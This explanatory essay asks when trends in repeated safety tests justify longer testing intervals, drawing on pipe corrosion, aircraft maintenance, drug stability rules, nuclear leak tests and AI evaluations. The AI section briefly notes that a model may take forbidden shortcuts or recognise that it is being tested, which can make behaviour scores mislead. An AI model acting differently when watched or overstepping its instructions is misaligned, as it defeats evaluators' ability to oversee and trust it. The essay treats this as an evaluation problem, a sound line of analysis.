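# Whether trends in repeated safety evaluation results can justify longer testing intervals

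## What a series of test results must show before the next test can wait

Operators of hazardous systems test them repeatedly. Refineries measure pipe thickness every few years, airlines look inside engines after a set number of flying hours, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) check their models for dangerous abilities before and after release. The testing interval is the time, or the amount of change to the system, that an operator allows between safety tests. When a system has passed the same test several times, or its scores have drifted slowly and predictably, the operator may propose a longer interval. The support that earlier results give this proposal ranges from strong to almost none.

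People repeat a test because its result describes the system only as it was when tested. Afterwards, metal corrodes, software changes, and users find new ways to use a product. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot and calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking abilities and safeguards over time.

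The first reason to test less often is the time that tests take. The AI Security Institute estimates that a light round of automated tests on an AI model takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A deep round, in which specialists attack the model by hand and researchers may compare people working with and without its help, can take several weeks. Tests can also do damage. Ineris, the French institute for industrial risk, warns that measuring the thickness of an insulated pipe can break the insulation's seal, after which the pipe may corrode underneath. Hurried tests are also often poor. The AI Security Institute found quality assurance hard under deadline, so it designs and reviews its tests before it receives the model. An operator who must test every month has little time to build a better test for the next year, so a request for a longer interval is not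 necessarily an attempt to cut corners.

### Extrapolating a measured drift

Operators defend longer intervals with two arguments that are easy to confuse but need different evidence. The drift argument is that a measured quantity has been changing slowly and will take a long time to reach a dangerous level. The argument from passes is that the system has taken many tests and passed them all.

The drift argument starts from a threshold, the result at which the system no longer counts as safe enough without further measures. The distance between the latest result and the threshold is the margin. The operator also needs a figure for the fastest rate at which the quantity could plausibly move, and one for the response time, meaning the time needed to act once a test shows that the threshold is near or crossed. Then:

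longest safe interval = (margin ÷ fastest plausible rate of change) − response time

If the next test comes after an interval *I* and the operator then needs time *R* to act, the quantity can keep moving for *I* + *R*. At a rate *r*, it moves by *r*(*I* + *R*), which must not exceed the margin *M*. So *I* can be at most *M*/*r* − *R*.

Suppose that a safeguard fails in 4% of test trials, that the threshold is 10%, and that the failure rate can rise by at most one percentage point a month. The rate could then reach the threshold in six months. If a repair takes two months, the next test can wait four months. In the worst case, the rate will be 8% at that test and will reach 10% just as the repair is finished. If the operator waited six months to test, the rate in that same case would already be 10% when the repair began.

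The most important part of the formula is its use of the fastest plausible rate of increase. If the failure rate had risen by half a point a month on average, an operator who used that average would set the next test ten months away. If the failure rate then rose by one point a month, the system would pass its threshold four months before that test.

Pipe inspectors use a simpler rule. They calculate the pipe's remaining life, which is how long the wall would take to corrode to its minimum thickness at a constant rate, and measure again when half that time has passed. According to Reliamag's *API 510, 570, and 653 Inspection Intervals*, the American Petroleum Institute's piping code caps the interval between thickness measurements at half the remaining life or a fixed maximum for the class of pipe, whichever is shorter. For certain corrosion assessments of gas pipelines, the U.S. regulation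 *49 C.F.R. § 192.939 What are the required reassessment intervals?* sets the interval at half the time the largest remaining defect would take to grow to a critical size.

In the worked example the remaining life is six months, so the half-remaining-life rule calls for a test after three months, one month earlier than the formula above. Testing a month earlier gives some protection against a wrong estimate. With a test at three months and two months for repairs, the system stays below 10% as long as its failure rate rises by no more than 1.2 points a month. With a test at four months, any rise faster than one point a month would take it past 10% before the repairs were finished. But the half-remaining-life rule ignores response time, which matters when little life remains. If the latest result had been 7%, the remaining life would be three months. The rule would allow six weeks before the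 next test and leave six weeks for a two-month repair, whereas the formula would allow one month before the test. The half-remaining-life rule is more cautious than the formula only when the remaining life is more than twice the response time.

The rule does correct the common mistake of assuming that something expected to last until a given date can go untested until then. Inspectioneering (2017), a trade journal for plant inspectors, gives the example of equipment with seven years of remaining life in a plant that runs for five years between shutdowns. The equipment should survive the run, but the rule requires a check at half the remaining life, which is three and a half years and falls before the run ends.

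Ineris found that some French refineries set the time until the next measurement by multiplying the remaining life by a fixed 0.5 or 0.8, while others choose a factor between 0.1 and 1 according to how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. With a factor chosen this way, a pipe with fifteen years left might be measured again after anywhere from eighteen months to the full fifteen years. Refineries also have to choose a corrosion rate. The rate between the two latest measurements reflects recent changes but is sensitive to measurement error, while the rate since the first measurement is steadier but can miss an acceleration. Ineris advises calculating rates at every measuring point and using the worst. In most cases the calculated deadline fell after the regulatory maximum of six or twelve years, so the refineries used the maximum instead.

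### Citing a run of passes

A record of passes can support an upper bound on how often the system fails, but it contains no rate of change, so the interval formula does not apply to it.

If each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which *n* straight passes would have a 5% chance of occurring, so it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

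By the rule of three, twenty passes without a failure give an upper 95% bound on the failure rate of about 15% (13.9% by the exact calculation), and three thousand give 0.1%. For two passes the rule gives an impossible 150%, because the approximation only works when the failure rate is small. The exact bound, 1 − √0.05, is about 78%. A system that fails three times in four would still pass two tests in a row about once in sixteen attempts, so passes in two consecutive years are very weak evidence on their own. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for series of more than thirty patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They were writing for fellow surgeons, and had in mind those who claimed zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their own series of operations.

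The rule of three's assumptions cause more trouble than its approximation. A textbook summary, O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, lists them as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Twenty inspections of one spot on a pipe are hardly twenty independent trials of the pipe, and neither are twenty near-copies of one question independent trials of an AI model. The assumption of constant probability is a more serious problem, because an operator who wants to wait longer needs to know whether the failure probability will stay the same, and the rule of three assumes that it will. A long clean record can show that failures were rare during the period of the tests, but someone has to argue separately that the next period will be similar.

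Even if the failure probability is constant, a longer interval leaves faults undetected for longer. A fault that appears at a random moment between two tests goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so doubling the interval roughly doubles the time the system spends broken without anyone knowing.

There is also a dispute about whether to use the 95% bound at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues against it from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is already known, and updates it with the data. On this view, choosing the bound to be conservative can be counterproductive when the figure is used in a further calculation. For example, an analyst might have to choose between an old device with a well-measured failure rate of 10% and a new one that has passed all of its twenty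 tests. An analyst who treats the new device's bound of 15% as an estimate will keep the old one, perhaps wrongly. The paper recommends putting all the available information into the prior. Using a prior meant to contain no information does not solve the problem, because there are several such priors and they give different results. After twenty passes, one standard choice gives an expected failure rate of 4.5% and another gives 2.4%.

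The objection is sound for decisions that weigh expected costs, and engineers often know a good deal about similar equipment. It is weaker for a system unlike any other, because the prior would be mostly guesswork and two honest analysts could reach very different intervals. The 95% bound at least shows how much the tests establish without a prior.

Recording only that a system passed also hides the margin. If the threshold is 10%, results of 9.9% and 1% are both recorded as passes. The AI Security Institute therefore recommends tests that show how close a system is to a threshold it has not crossed, for example by giving partial credit for incomplete solutions or by splitting a hard task into milestones. With graded scores, an operator can check a run of passes for drift.

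### Four conditions for waiting longer

A trend justifies a longer interval when four conditions hold:

1. The quantity is monotone, meaning that it moves in one direction only, as wear and corrosion do.
2. The test measures that quantity, in the place and the circumstances where the harm would arise.
3. The rate of change is stationary: the process behind it keeps the same speed and the same variability over time.
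4. The margin exceeds the measurement error plus the largest plausible jump.

Monotone change matters because tests measure a system only at the end points of an interval. If a failure rate climbs by five points and falls by four before the next test, the results show a rise of one point. The system may have spent weeks above its threshold, and the operator's estimate of the fastest rate of change will be far too low. Wear only increases, so it is always worst at the end of an interval, when the inspection takes place.

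A stationary rate can vary, but it must vary in the future as it did in the past. Otherwise the fastest rate on record can't be used to predict the fastest future rate. *Guidance for Inspection Reassessment Intervals*, from the American pipeline safety regulator PHMSA, tells operators to consider changes in operation or environment that might alter how fast a defect grows, because growth rates may not remain constant from one inspection to the next. Refineries face this problem when they buy cheaper, more acidic crude oil. Ineris cites reference corrosion rates of several millimetres a year for the acids in such oil, and in extreme cases more than a centimetre, which would destroy an eight-millimetre wall in under ten months. The industry regards these rates as conservative.

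If the 4% failure rate in the earlier safeguard example came from eight failures in 200 trials, the sampling error is about 2.7 points either way. If the true rate is already 6.7%, the margin shrinks from six points to 3.3 and the interval from four months to about six weeks. Allowing for a sudden jump of two points as well leaves a margin of 1.3 points. This still narrowly meets the margin condition, but the interval formula gives a negative result. The repair takes two months and the threshold may be 1.3 months away, so the operator should start the repair now.

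Breaking these conditions leads to two kinds of failure. A sudden failure develops within a single testing interval, so no earlier test shows it coming. It happens when the rate stops being stationary or when a jump exceeds the margin. An example is the pipe that begins to carry acid crude, if its next measurement is years away. A hidden failure is already present, but the test in use cannot detect it because the test does not measure the quantity that matters. More frequent testing protects against sudden failures but not hidden ones, where the extra passes may make the operator more confident.

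The US Chemical Safety Board traced the June 2019 fire at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery to a ruptured steel elbow in a pipe that carried hydrocarbons and hydrofluoric acid (CSB, 2022). The refinery monitored wall thickness at 141 points on that piping circuit, but none were on the elbow, which corroded faster because it contained far more nickel and copper than the pipe around it. The refinery's default rule was to replace pipe that had thinned to 0.180 inch. Investigators measured 0.011 inch at the elbow's thinnest point.

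The Board's figures allow a rough reconstruction. The wall was 0.322 inch thick when the pipe went into service in 1973, and a neighbouring section still measured 0.287 inch after the fire. At its average rate of loss, that section had about 140 years of life left, which would have justified waiting half that time, 70 years, before the next measurement. If the elbow also thinned at a steady rate, it fell below the replacement thickness in the mid-1990s. The elbow's corrosion may well have been monotone and stationary for 46 years, but nobody measured it.

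### How common steady wear is

The drift argument suits equipment that wears out. In 1978 Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines published a study of airline maintenance that showed that little of an aircraft's equipment does. For many components, the airline had plotted the probability that a unit that reached a given age would fail soon afterwards. It was rapidly extending the time between overhauls and wanted to check that this was not making the equipment less reliable.

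The curves fell into six patterns. Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* lists the shares, though as shares of failures, whereas Nowlan and Heap counted the items that they had studied:

| Failure probability as the item ages | Share of items |
|---|---|
| High at first, then low, then rising at a wear-out age | 4% |
| Constant or slowly rising, then a wear-out age | 2% |
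| Gradually rising, with no distinct wear-out age | 5% |
| Low when new, then a quick rise to a constant level | 7% |
| Constant at all ages | 14% |
| High at first, then constant or very slowly rising | 68% |

Only 6% of the items had a pronounced wear-out age, and 89% showed no wear-out. Scheduled overhauls did little good for most complex items, and they could raise the failure rate by returning a stable item to the early period when failures are more likely.

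These shares count types of equipment without regard to how dangerous a failure would be. The small minority with a wear-out age includes parts whose failure could be dangerous, since it covers every part of the aircraft's structure as well as simple items such as tyres and brake pads. Equipment with a constant failure probability can still give warning before it fails. A crack, for example, may start at any age and then grow at a predictable speed, so regular inspection can catch it. Nowlan and Heap required three things before relying on such inspections: a detectable loss of resistance to failure, a definable warning state, and a reasonably consistent time between the warning and the failure.

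Their figures for one jet engine also show that an overall failure rate can understate the added risk of a longer interval. Raising the engine's age limit from 1,000 to 2,000 hours increased its overall failure rate by 13.5%, from 0.37 to 0.42 failures per thousand hours. But the chance of failure in the last 200 hours before the limit rose by 52%, from 7.5% to 11.4%.

For parts that deteriorated visibly, the airline based the interval on the latest result. Inspectors examined certain vanes in the Boeing 747's engine through a borescope, a narrow optical tube. They returned after 600 hours if the holes burnt in a vane were small, and after 200 or 75 hours if they were larger. At the worst stage of damage permitted, the aircraft had a one-time allowance of at most 30 hours to fly back for repair.

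### What changes when the system is an AI model

The AI models these tests evaluate are neural networks. A model's outputs depend on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Developers release successive versions with different parameters. They either train a new version from scratch or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples.

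A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as breaking into a computer network. A behaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it stays within its instructions when a forbidden shortcut would finish the job. A capability evaluation can miss abilities because its score depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, software tools or further training. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit the most that a well-motivated user might. A behaviour score can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested.

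Retesting an unchanged model differs from testing its successor. If the model, its tools and the test all stay the same, two results should differ only by chance, and an evaluator can pool the trials and apply the rule of three, provided that the trials are independent. Time alone does not change such a model, but the institute lists changes after release that should prompt a new test, including web search, a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) and access to fine-tuning. It also lists discoveries by outsiders, such as a new way around the safeguards or new software that lets a model act as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself. Each of these is a trigger, an event that requires a new test regardless of the scheduled interval.

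Twenty passes by one version of a model put a limit on that version's likely failure rate, but applying the result to the next version requires an assumption about how much training can change that rate. The drift argument can still work if the operator measures the testing interval in versions or training computation, rather than in years, as a pipe inspector does. If the failure rate could rise by at most three percentage points per version, a six-point margin would cover two versions, minus any that the developer releases while it prepares its response. A limit on the rise per version is harder to defend than a corrosion rate because each version results from new decisions about data and training methods. The AI Security Institute faced the same difficulty when it considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which resemble the model due for release and are available earlier.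 The institute considered it an open scientific question how to define sufficient resemblance.

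## Medicines: a written rule for extrapolating a trend, and the impurity it missed

The expiry date on a box of tablets usually rests on the drift argument. The manufacturer stores samples, measures how fast they deteriorate, and works out how long the medicine will stay within its limits. It often does this before any sample has reached that age, because waiting two years to support a two-year expiry date would delay the sale of a new drug. Regulators let companies extend the trend beyond the data, but a written rule limits how far.

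Regulators call the result either a retest period or a shelf life. A retest period applies to a drug substance, the active ingredient in bulk, and is the time for which the substance should stay within its specification under proper storage. When it ends, the manufacturer can test a batch again and, if the batch passes, use it immediately. A retest period is therefore an ordinary testing interval. A shelf life applies to a drug product, such as the finished tablet, and ends on the expiry date. A shelf life depends more on the trend, because nobody will test the tablets once a patient has them at home.

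The rule comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies write common technical guidelines. ICH endorsed its guideline on extrapolation, Q1E, in February 2003. The US Food and Drug Administration published the American edition, *Q1E Evaluation of Stability Data*, in 2004 as a nonbinding recommendation.

At an assembly in Prague in November 2026, ICH adopted a single stability guideline, Q1, which supersedes Q1E and its companions, according to GMP-Verlag's *Revised ICH Q1 Draft for Consultation*. The final text came out on 26 November with several changes from the April 2025 draft, and regulators can now implement it, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026). The Q1E limits described below applied for the two decades before that.

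### From assay results to an expiry date

The company tests at least three batches, because the expiry date will apply to every later batch made and packaged in a similar way. It keeps them under the storage conditions on the label and tests them at set times, typically every three months in the first year. The central measurement is the assay, which gives the amount of active ingredient left as a percentage of the amount on the label. The company also measures degradation products, how fast a tablet dissolves, and other attributes. FDA recommends that the company assess each attribute separately and propose a shelf life no longer than the shortest that any of them supports.

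For the assay, the company fits a straight line to the results over time. The justification is chemical, since FDA accepts that the assay can generally be assumed to follow zero-order kinetics in long-term storage, so the same amount of ingredient disappears each month however much is left. Before pooling the batches, the company tests statistically whether they deteriorate alike. It uses a significance level of 0.25 instead of the customary 0.05, so a fairly small difference is enough to prevent pooling. If the batches differ, the company bases the shelf life on the worst one.

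The slope of the fitted line is only an estimate, so the company draws a second line below it, the one-sided 95% confidence limit for the average assay. At any given month, 95% of such studies would produce a limit below the true average. The supported shelf life ends where this lower line meets the acceptance limit. The company needs only the lower confidence limit because the amount of active ingredient falls with age. For a degradation product, which accumulates, it would use the upper one.

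Suppose that a company assays three similar batches at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, which gives fifteen results. The fitted line starts at 100% and falls by 0.2 percentage points a month, and the lowest acceptable assay is 95%. The fitted line reaches 95% at 25 months. At month *t*, the confidence limit lies below the fitted line by

*k* × *s* × √(1/*n* + (*t* − *m*)²/*S*)

Here *n* is the number of results, *m* is the average month of testing (6), and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each result's testing month and that average (270). The standard deviation of the results around the fitted line is *s*, and *k* is a multiplier from statistical tables, 1.77 for fifteen results. If *s* is 0.48 points, the gap is 0.38 points at 12 months and 0.81 points at 21 months. The fitted line is at 95.8% at 21 months, so the confidence limit has just reached 95%. The company can propose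 21 months, four fewer than the fitted line alone would give.

The gap widens with time because a small error in the slope causes a larger error the further the line is extended. More batches, more precise assays or a longer study would narrow it. A single batch with the same slope and scatter would support only about seventeen and a half months.

Shelf life also depends on the level at which a batch starts. Losing 0.2 points a month, a batch that left the factory at 99% would reach 95% after 20 months, one month before its expiry date. FDA therefore wants an extrapolated shelf life to hold even for a future batch that only just passes its release tests. It also warns that a company can overestimate the shelf life if its test batches start above 100%. In this example, starting two points higher would appear to add about eight months.

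### How far the line may run

The confidence limit allows for scatter in the results but assumes that the trend is a straight line. If degradation products began to speed up further degradation at month 15, twelve months of data might show no sign of it. FDA concedes that the data can check the assumed pattern only over the period they cover. Q1E therefore caps the extrapolation according to the length of the record, however favourable the calculation.

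The cap also depends on accelerated tests, in which the company stores further samples in harsher conditions, typically at 40°C and 75% relative humidity for six months. Heat speeds up most chemical reactions, so these samples can give early warning of trouble. If they show a significant change, such as a 5% loss of active ingredient, the company looks at samples from an intermediate condition, typically 30°C. For medicines that people keep at room temperature, the caps are as follows:

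| Test results | Longest shelf life | With 12 months of data |
|---|---|---|
| No significant change in accelerated tests, and either nearly flat results or a statistical analysis that supports the proposal | Twice the period of data, and at most 12 months beyond it | 24 months |
| No significant change in accelerated tests, but results that drift or vary, without a statistical analysis | One and a half times the period of data, and at most 6 months beyond it | 18 months |
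| Significant change in accelerated tests but none at the intermediate condition, with a statistical analysis that supports the proposal | One and a half times the period of data, and at most 6 months beyond it | 18 months |
| The same, without a statistical analysis | 3 months beyond the period of data | 15 months |
| Significant change at the intermediate condition | The period of data, or less | 12 months or less |

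Unless the results are nearly flat, any extrapolation also needs supporting evidence, such as satisfactory long-term results from development batches with a closely related formulation. The caps are lower for refrigerated medicines. For those, a company can claim at most one and a half times the period covered by the data, and no more than six months beyond it. If accelerated tests show a significant change, the company can claim nothing beyond that period.

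If the accelerated samples were stable, the cap makes no difference in the worked example, because 21 months is less than 24. A more stable drug might lose only 0.125 points a month with the same scatter. Its fitted line would reach 95% at 40 months and its confidence limit at about 30, but the company could still claim only 24. To claim 30 months, it would need 18 months of data.

This makes Q1E stricter about favorable trends than the pipe inspectors' rule of waiting for half the predicted remaining life. Under the pipe rule, a very slow measured rate justifies a very long wait. Under Q1E, a drug that seemed likely to last ten years would get the same 24 months as one that seemed likely to last three, until the company had tested it for longer. Manufacturers may therefore discard sound medicine, at least until they have the data for a longer expiry date. That seems acceptable, because the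 alternative is to rely on a part of the trend line that nobody has observed.

### Why the inference usually holds

Drug degradation comes close to meeting all four conditions for waiting longer. Active ingredient that has broken down does not normally re-form in the tablet, so the measured amount only falls, apart from measurement error. The breakdown should continue at the same rate as long as the formulation, packaging and temperature do not change. The manufacturer controls the formulation and packaging, and during the study it also controls the temperature. According to *Which GMP Requirements Apply to Stability Studies in the Pharmaceutical Industry?*, a summary of manufacturing rules, the chambers that hold the samples need continuous temperature and humidity monitoring and an alarm system.

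The company also checks the extrapolation, often before any patient depends on it. Suppose the company applies for approval with 12 months of data, receives a shelf life of 24 months, and starts selling fresh tablets a year later. The original samples are by then two years old. If degradation sped up at month 15, the company will have seen it before any tablet on sale reached that age. FDA asks companies to verify an extrapolated shelf life as soon as the later data arrive, and to schedule one test for the end of the extrapolated period. An operator with a single ageing plant can't check a trend this way, because it has no older copy of the plant to monitor.

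The original samples cannot reveal a later change in manufacturing, such as a new impurity in a raw material. To detect such changes, the manufacturer runs an ongoing stability programme, which tests at least one representative production batch from every year that it makes the product. The programme is well suited to detecting a lasting change in the process, but it can easily miss a single bad batch because one batch a year is a small share of a large output.

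### Ranitidine and the substance nobody measured

The stomach-acid drug ranitidine (Zantac) had been on the American market since 1983, so manufacturers had decades of stability data. On 13 September 2019 the FDA announced that some ranitidine medicines contained low levels of N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen. Manufacturers had not routinely tested ranitidine for NDMA. Regulators had begun to look for it in medicines only the year before, after it was found in the blood-pressure drug valsartan.

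The first measurements were misleading. Valisure, an online pharmacy with its own laboratory, had reported millions of nanograms of NDMA per tablet. The FDA found that Valisure's method heated the samples, which created NDMA during the test. The agency found far less with a method that avoided high temperatures. Some products still exceeded its acceptable daily intake of 96 nanograms (0.32 parts per million of a 300-milligram daily dose), and the FDA asked companies to recall any that did. In November 2019 it compared the levels it was finding to those in grilled or smoked meat.

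Those results showed how much NDMA the samples contained on the day of the test, but not how fast the amount was growing. Further testing showed that NDMA in ranitidine increased even under normal storage, and significantly so at higher temperatures, including some it might reach in transport or in people's homes. Older products contained more NDMA. On 1 April 2020 the FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine from the American market immediately. Many of the samples the FDA tested had been within the acceptable limit, but it did not know how or for how long the tablets people were buying had been stored.

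A perfect record of assay results would not have revealed this. A drop of 0.2 points in the assay, one month's loss in the worked example, is 2,000 parts per million. The NDMA limit, 0.32 parts per million, is about six thousand times smaller. FDA tells companies to consider how a drug degrades and to check its mass balance, meaning whether the degradation products account for the lost ingredient, but a loss of 0.32 parts per million is far too small for that check to detect. Accelerated tests at 40°C would have sped up the formation of NDMA, but only a laboratory that measured NDMA would have noticed.

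NDMA was thus a hidden failure, but it grew slowly and in one direction, the kind of change Q1E handles well. Suppose a tablet contains 0.05 parts per million of NDMA when it leaves the factory and gains 0.03 a month. It reaches the limit after nine months. Even if its assay supports 21 months, its shelf life is nine months at most, because Q1E bases shelf life on the attribute that supports the shortest period.

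The mistake lay in the list of attributes, not in Q1E's extrapolation. But the expiry date depends on both, and the statistics apply only to the attributes on the list. The 95% confidence limit for ranitidine's assay could have been correct while the tablets became unacceptable for another reason. In September 2020 the FDA recommended that manufacturers assess their medicines for the risk of nitrosamines, the chemical family that includes NDMA, and test those at risk.

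## Nuclear plants: leak tests made rarer after passes, and an inspection postponed at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides how often the owners of American reactors must test them. In 1995 it let plants with good results go ten years between leak tests of the whole reactor building, instead of a little over three. In 2001 it let Davis-Besse, a plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, postpone an inspection by about seven weeks. That delay became notorious after the plant shut down and workers cleaning the lid of the reactor vessel found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through six inches of steel.

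### Testing a building for leaks

A reactor stands inside a containment, a sealed structure meant to hold back radioactive gas if the fuel melts. In the whole-building test, which the NRC calls Type A, the operator pumps air into the containment up to the peak pressure of a design-basis accident, then uses the pressure, temperature and humidity to calculate how fast the air is escaping. The limit is typically 0.1% of the air a day at pressurised-water reactors and 1% at boiling-water reactors. The test takes several days, including preparation. Nobody can enter the building during the test and the plant cannot restart until it is over, so the owner pays for replacement electricity.

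Local tests, Types B and C, check one part at a time, such as an airlock, a valve or the seal around an electrical cable. Operators can fit them around other work during a shutdown.

Under the original rules, operators tested most of these parts at least every two years and the whole building three times in ten years. If a building failed two whole-building tests in a row, its operator had to repeat the test at every refuelling, or about every eighteen months, until the building passed two in a row. Good results never lengthened the interval beyond the normal schedule.

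The 1995 amendment did both. NRC's *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011) gives operators a choice between the old schedule, Option A, and a schedule based on performance, Option B. A member of an NRC advisory committee later recalled that a plant qualified for the ten-year interval by performing well in two whole-building tests. Two passes are very weak evidence about a single building, as the rule of three implies, so the NRC needed another reason to accept them.

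### Why the NRC accepted ten years

*Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program* (NUREG-1493), a technical study by Dey, Skoblar and colleagues published in September 1995, gives the reasons. It first examines what the whole-building test found that local tests did not, using about 180 test reports from 110 reactors, which covered roughly 770 years of operation. Local tests had missed or could not have caught only five of the failures, and those leaks were barely over the limit. Similarly, in an industry council's survey of 144 whole-building tests, leakage exceeded the limit in 23, but in 14 of those the excess came from leaks that local tests had already found. The operators had repaired these leaks before the whole-building test and then, as the rules required, added them back to the result.

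The study also found that small leaks hardly matter, because most of the danger to the public comes from accidents in which the containment bursts or the radioactive material bypasses it, and a tighter building helps little in either case. The study estimated that the NRC could let containments leak ten to a hundred times as much without significantly changing the radiation dose to the population. Dey and colleagues therefore called the added risk of testing once in ten years "imperceptible". The NRC judged such risks against its safety goals, under which a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risks of accidental death and of death from cancer.

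These findings matter more than the two passes because the evidence that failures are rare came from the whole industry. The two tests mainly showed that a given plant was not an exception. Using a short record this way is reasonable if the plants are similar enough to pool their results.

### What a longer interval costs when nothing is getting worse

Testing less often leaves random faults undetected for longer even without a trend, because such a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. If these faults arise at a rate of *r* a year and the next test always finds them, the chance of one in an interval of *T* years is about *rT*, and the fraction of time the building has an undetected fault is about *rT*/2.

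With *r* at 0.01, or one fault per century of operation, the fraction is 1.7% when the operator tests every 3.3 years and 7.5% when it tests every fifteen. The formula slightly overstates the fraction for long intervals, because a fault cannot arise twice before the repair, and the exact figure for fifteen years is 7.1%.

The data in NUREG-1493 include five leaks in 770 years that only the whole-building test would find. That gives a rough rate of 0.65% a year, with a 95% upper bound of about 1.4%.

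| Interval between tests | Fraction of time with an undetected fault, at 1% a year | At 0.65% a year (five in 770 years) | At 1.4% a year (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.7% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| 10 years | 5% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| 15 years | 7.5% | 4.9% | 10% |

A containment leak can harm people only if an accident happens while the leak is there. The NRC had on file a yearly chance of core damage, meaning severe damage to the fuel, of about 1 in 20,000 for Davis-Besse. For a plant with that risk, at the middle rate in the table, lengthening the test interval from 3.3 years to 15 raises the chance of core damage coinciding with an undetected leak by about two in a million a year. That increase would be hard to accept if every such leak were large. The case for rarer tests therefore depends on the leaks being small. All five were, but five is a small sample for judging the worst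 leak that might occur.

Large openings do occur. In 1979, one reactor was found to have run for about a year and a half with two three-inch exhaust valves locked open. French operators guard against this with an instrument that monitors the air in the containment while the reactor runs. Dey and colleagues estimated that such monitoring finds a gross leak within a day to several weeks, whereas the periodic tests take six to twelve months on average. They judged the risk too low to justify requiring American plants to install the instrument.

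France already tested its buildings only once every ten years, with a condition that Option B's two-pass rule lacks. If the margin to the limit shrinks by more than 75% from one test to the next, and the operator cannot find and correct the cause, the next test is due within five years. This condition at least addresses drift, but it is loose. A building that has lost three quarters of its margin in ten years will, at the same rate, lose the rest in another three years and four months, well before the five-year deadline. This is tolerable because slightly exceeding the limit does little harm and the monitor would detect a large leak.

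### What the record could not show

Option B also let operators test valves and seals less often after two passes. Dey and colleagues found that a part that had failed once was quite likely to fail again within the next two operating cycles, either because it was wrong for the job or because it had been badly repaired. If a part got through two cycles without failing, its later failures looked random. They therefore recommended that a failed part pass at least two consecutive tests before operators tested it less often.

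Beyond that point they had to assume a constant failure rate. That assumption may well be right, and they saw no sign that ageing was making failures more common. But they acknowledged that the data could not settle the question, because operators had been testing, repairing and replacing these parts all along. Each repair returned the part to as-new condition or better, so the good record came partly from upkeep that a longer interval would reduce.

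They also found that failures clustered. At North Anna, a two-reactor plant in Virginia, a calculation that treated each valve's failures as independent predicted that all the valves on a single path would leak beyond the range of the instruments about once in 26 reactor-years. This happened three times in 27 reactor-years. Chance alone would produce three or more such events about one time in eleven, so the excess is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern of repeat failures.

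According to EPRI, the power industry's research institute, many operators applied from about 2001 for one-off extensions of the test interval to fifteen years. They could cite NUREG-1493, which EPRI summarises as finding an imperceptible increase in risk for intervals of up to twenty years. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, produces NEI 94-01, the guidance that plants follow under Option B. NEI (2005) proposed fifteen years as a standing interval in a draft revision, and NEI (2007) added leak-test results from 1995 to 2007. The NRC completed its safety evaluation of that revision in June 2008 and endorsed a later version, dated 2012, in 2023.

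Collecting results under the ten-year interval before extending it again resembles the drug regulators' rule that a longer expiry date needs a longer study. But twelve years is barely more than one interval, so few plants on the new schedule can have completed more than one or two whole-building tests. The case for the fifteen-year interval therefore still depended heavily on the risk calculation and the local tests.

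### Davis-Besse's case for seven more weeks

The water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Vertical metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid of the reactor vessel and hold the drives that move the control rods. In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. The pressure inside the vessel can eventually blow out a nozzle cracked in this way, leaving a hole through which the cooling water escapes.

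On 8 August 2001, in Bulletin 2001-01, the NRC asked the operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for the refuelling shutdown it had planned for 31 March 2002.

Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, reconstructed the negotiations in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). According to the report, the NRC had good grounds to think that Davis-Besse was already leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leakage were likely. The plant's licence forbade any leak through that part of the reactor. But NRC officials believed that to order a shutdown on those grounds they needed direct proof of a leak, which they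 could get only if the plant was shut down.

NRC staff drafted an order anyway, on the basis that a hazard might exist. At the end of November FirstEnergy offered instead to shut down by 16 February 2002, run the reactor 7°F cooler until then to slow the cracking, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle came out. One NRC official dismissed the measures as "window dressing". Within days, the NRC accepted the offer and dropped the order. Staff had seen value in the assigned operator, but they learned after the decision that he would also have his regular duties.

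The technical case for waiting was that the cracks found at other plants were small and, at the growth rate the NRC projected, would not get appreciably larger in seven weeks. The NRC also estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss of cooling water, and a 1 in 370 chance that such an accident would damage the core. Multiplying these gives an added chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. In its written assessment, the NRC put the chance for the seven weeks at 1 in 200,000, although a proportional share of the yearly figure would be about 1 in 140,000.

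Neither figure met the NRC's own limits. Its guidance on licence changes, Regulatory Guide 1.174, sorts proposals by how much they add to the yearly frequency of core damage:

| Added frequency of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 in 1,000,000 a year | The NRC generally considers approval without further analysis |
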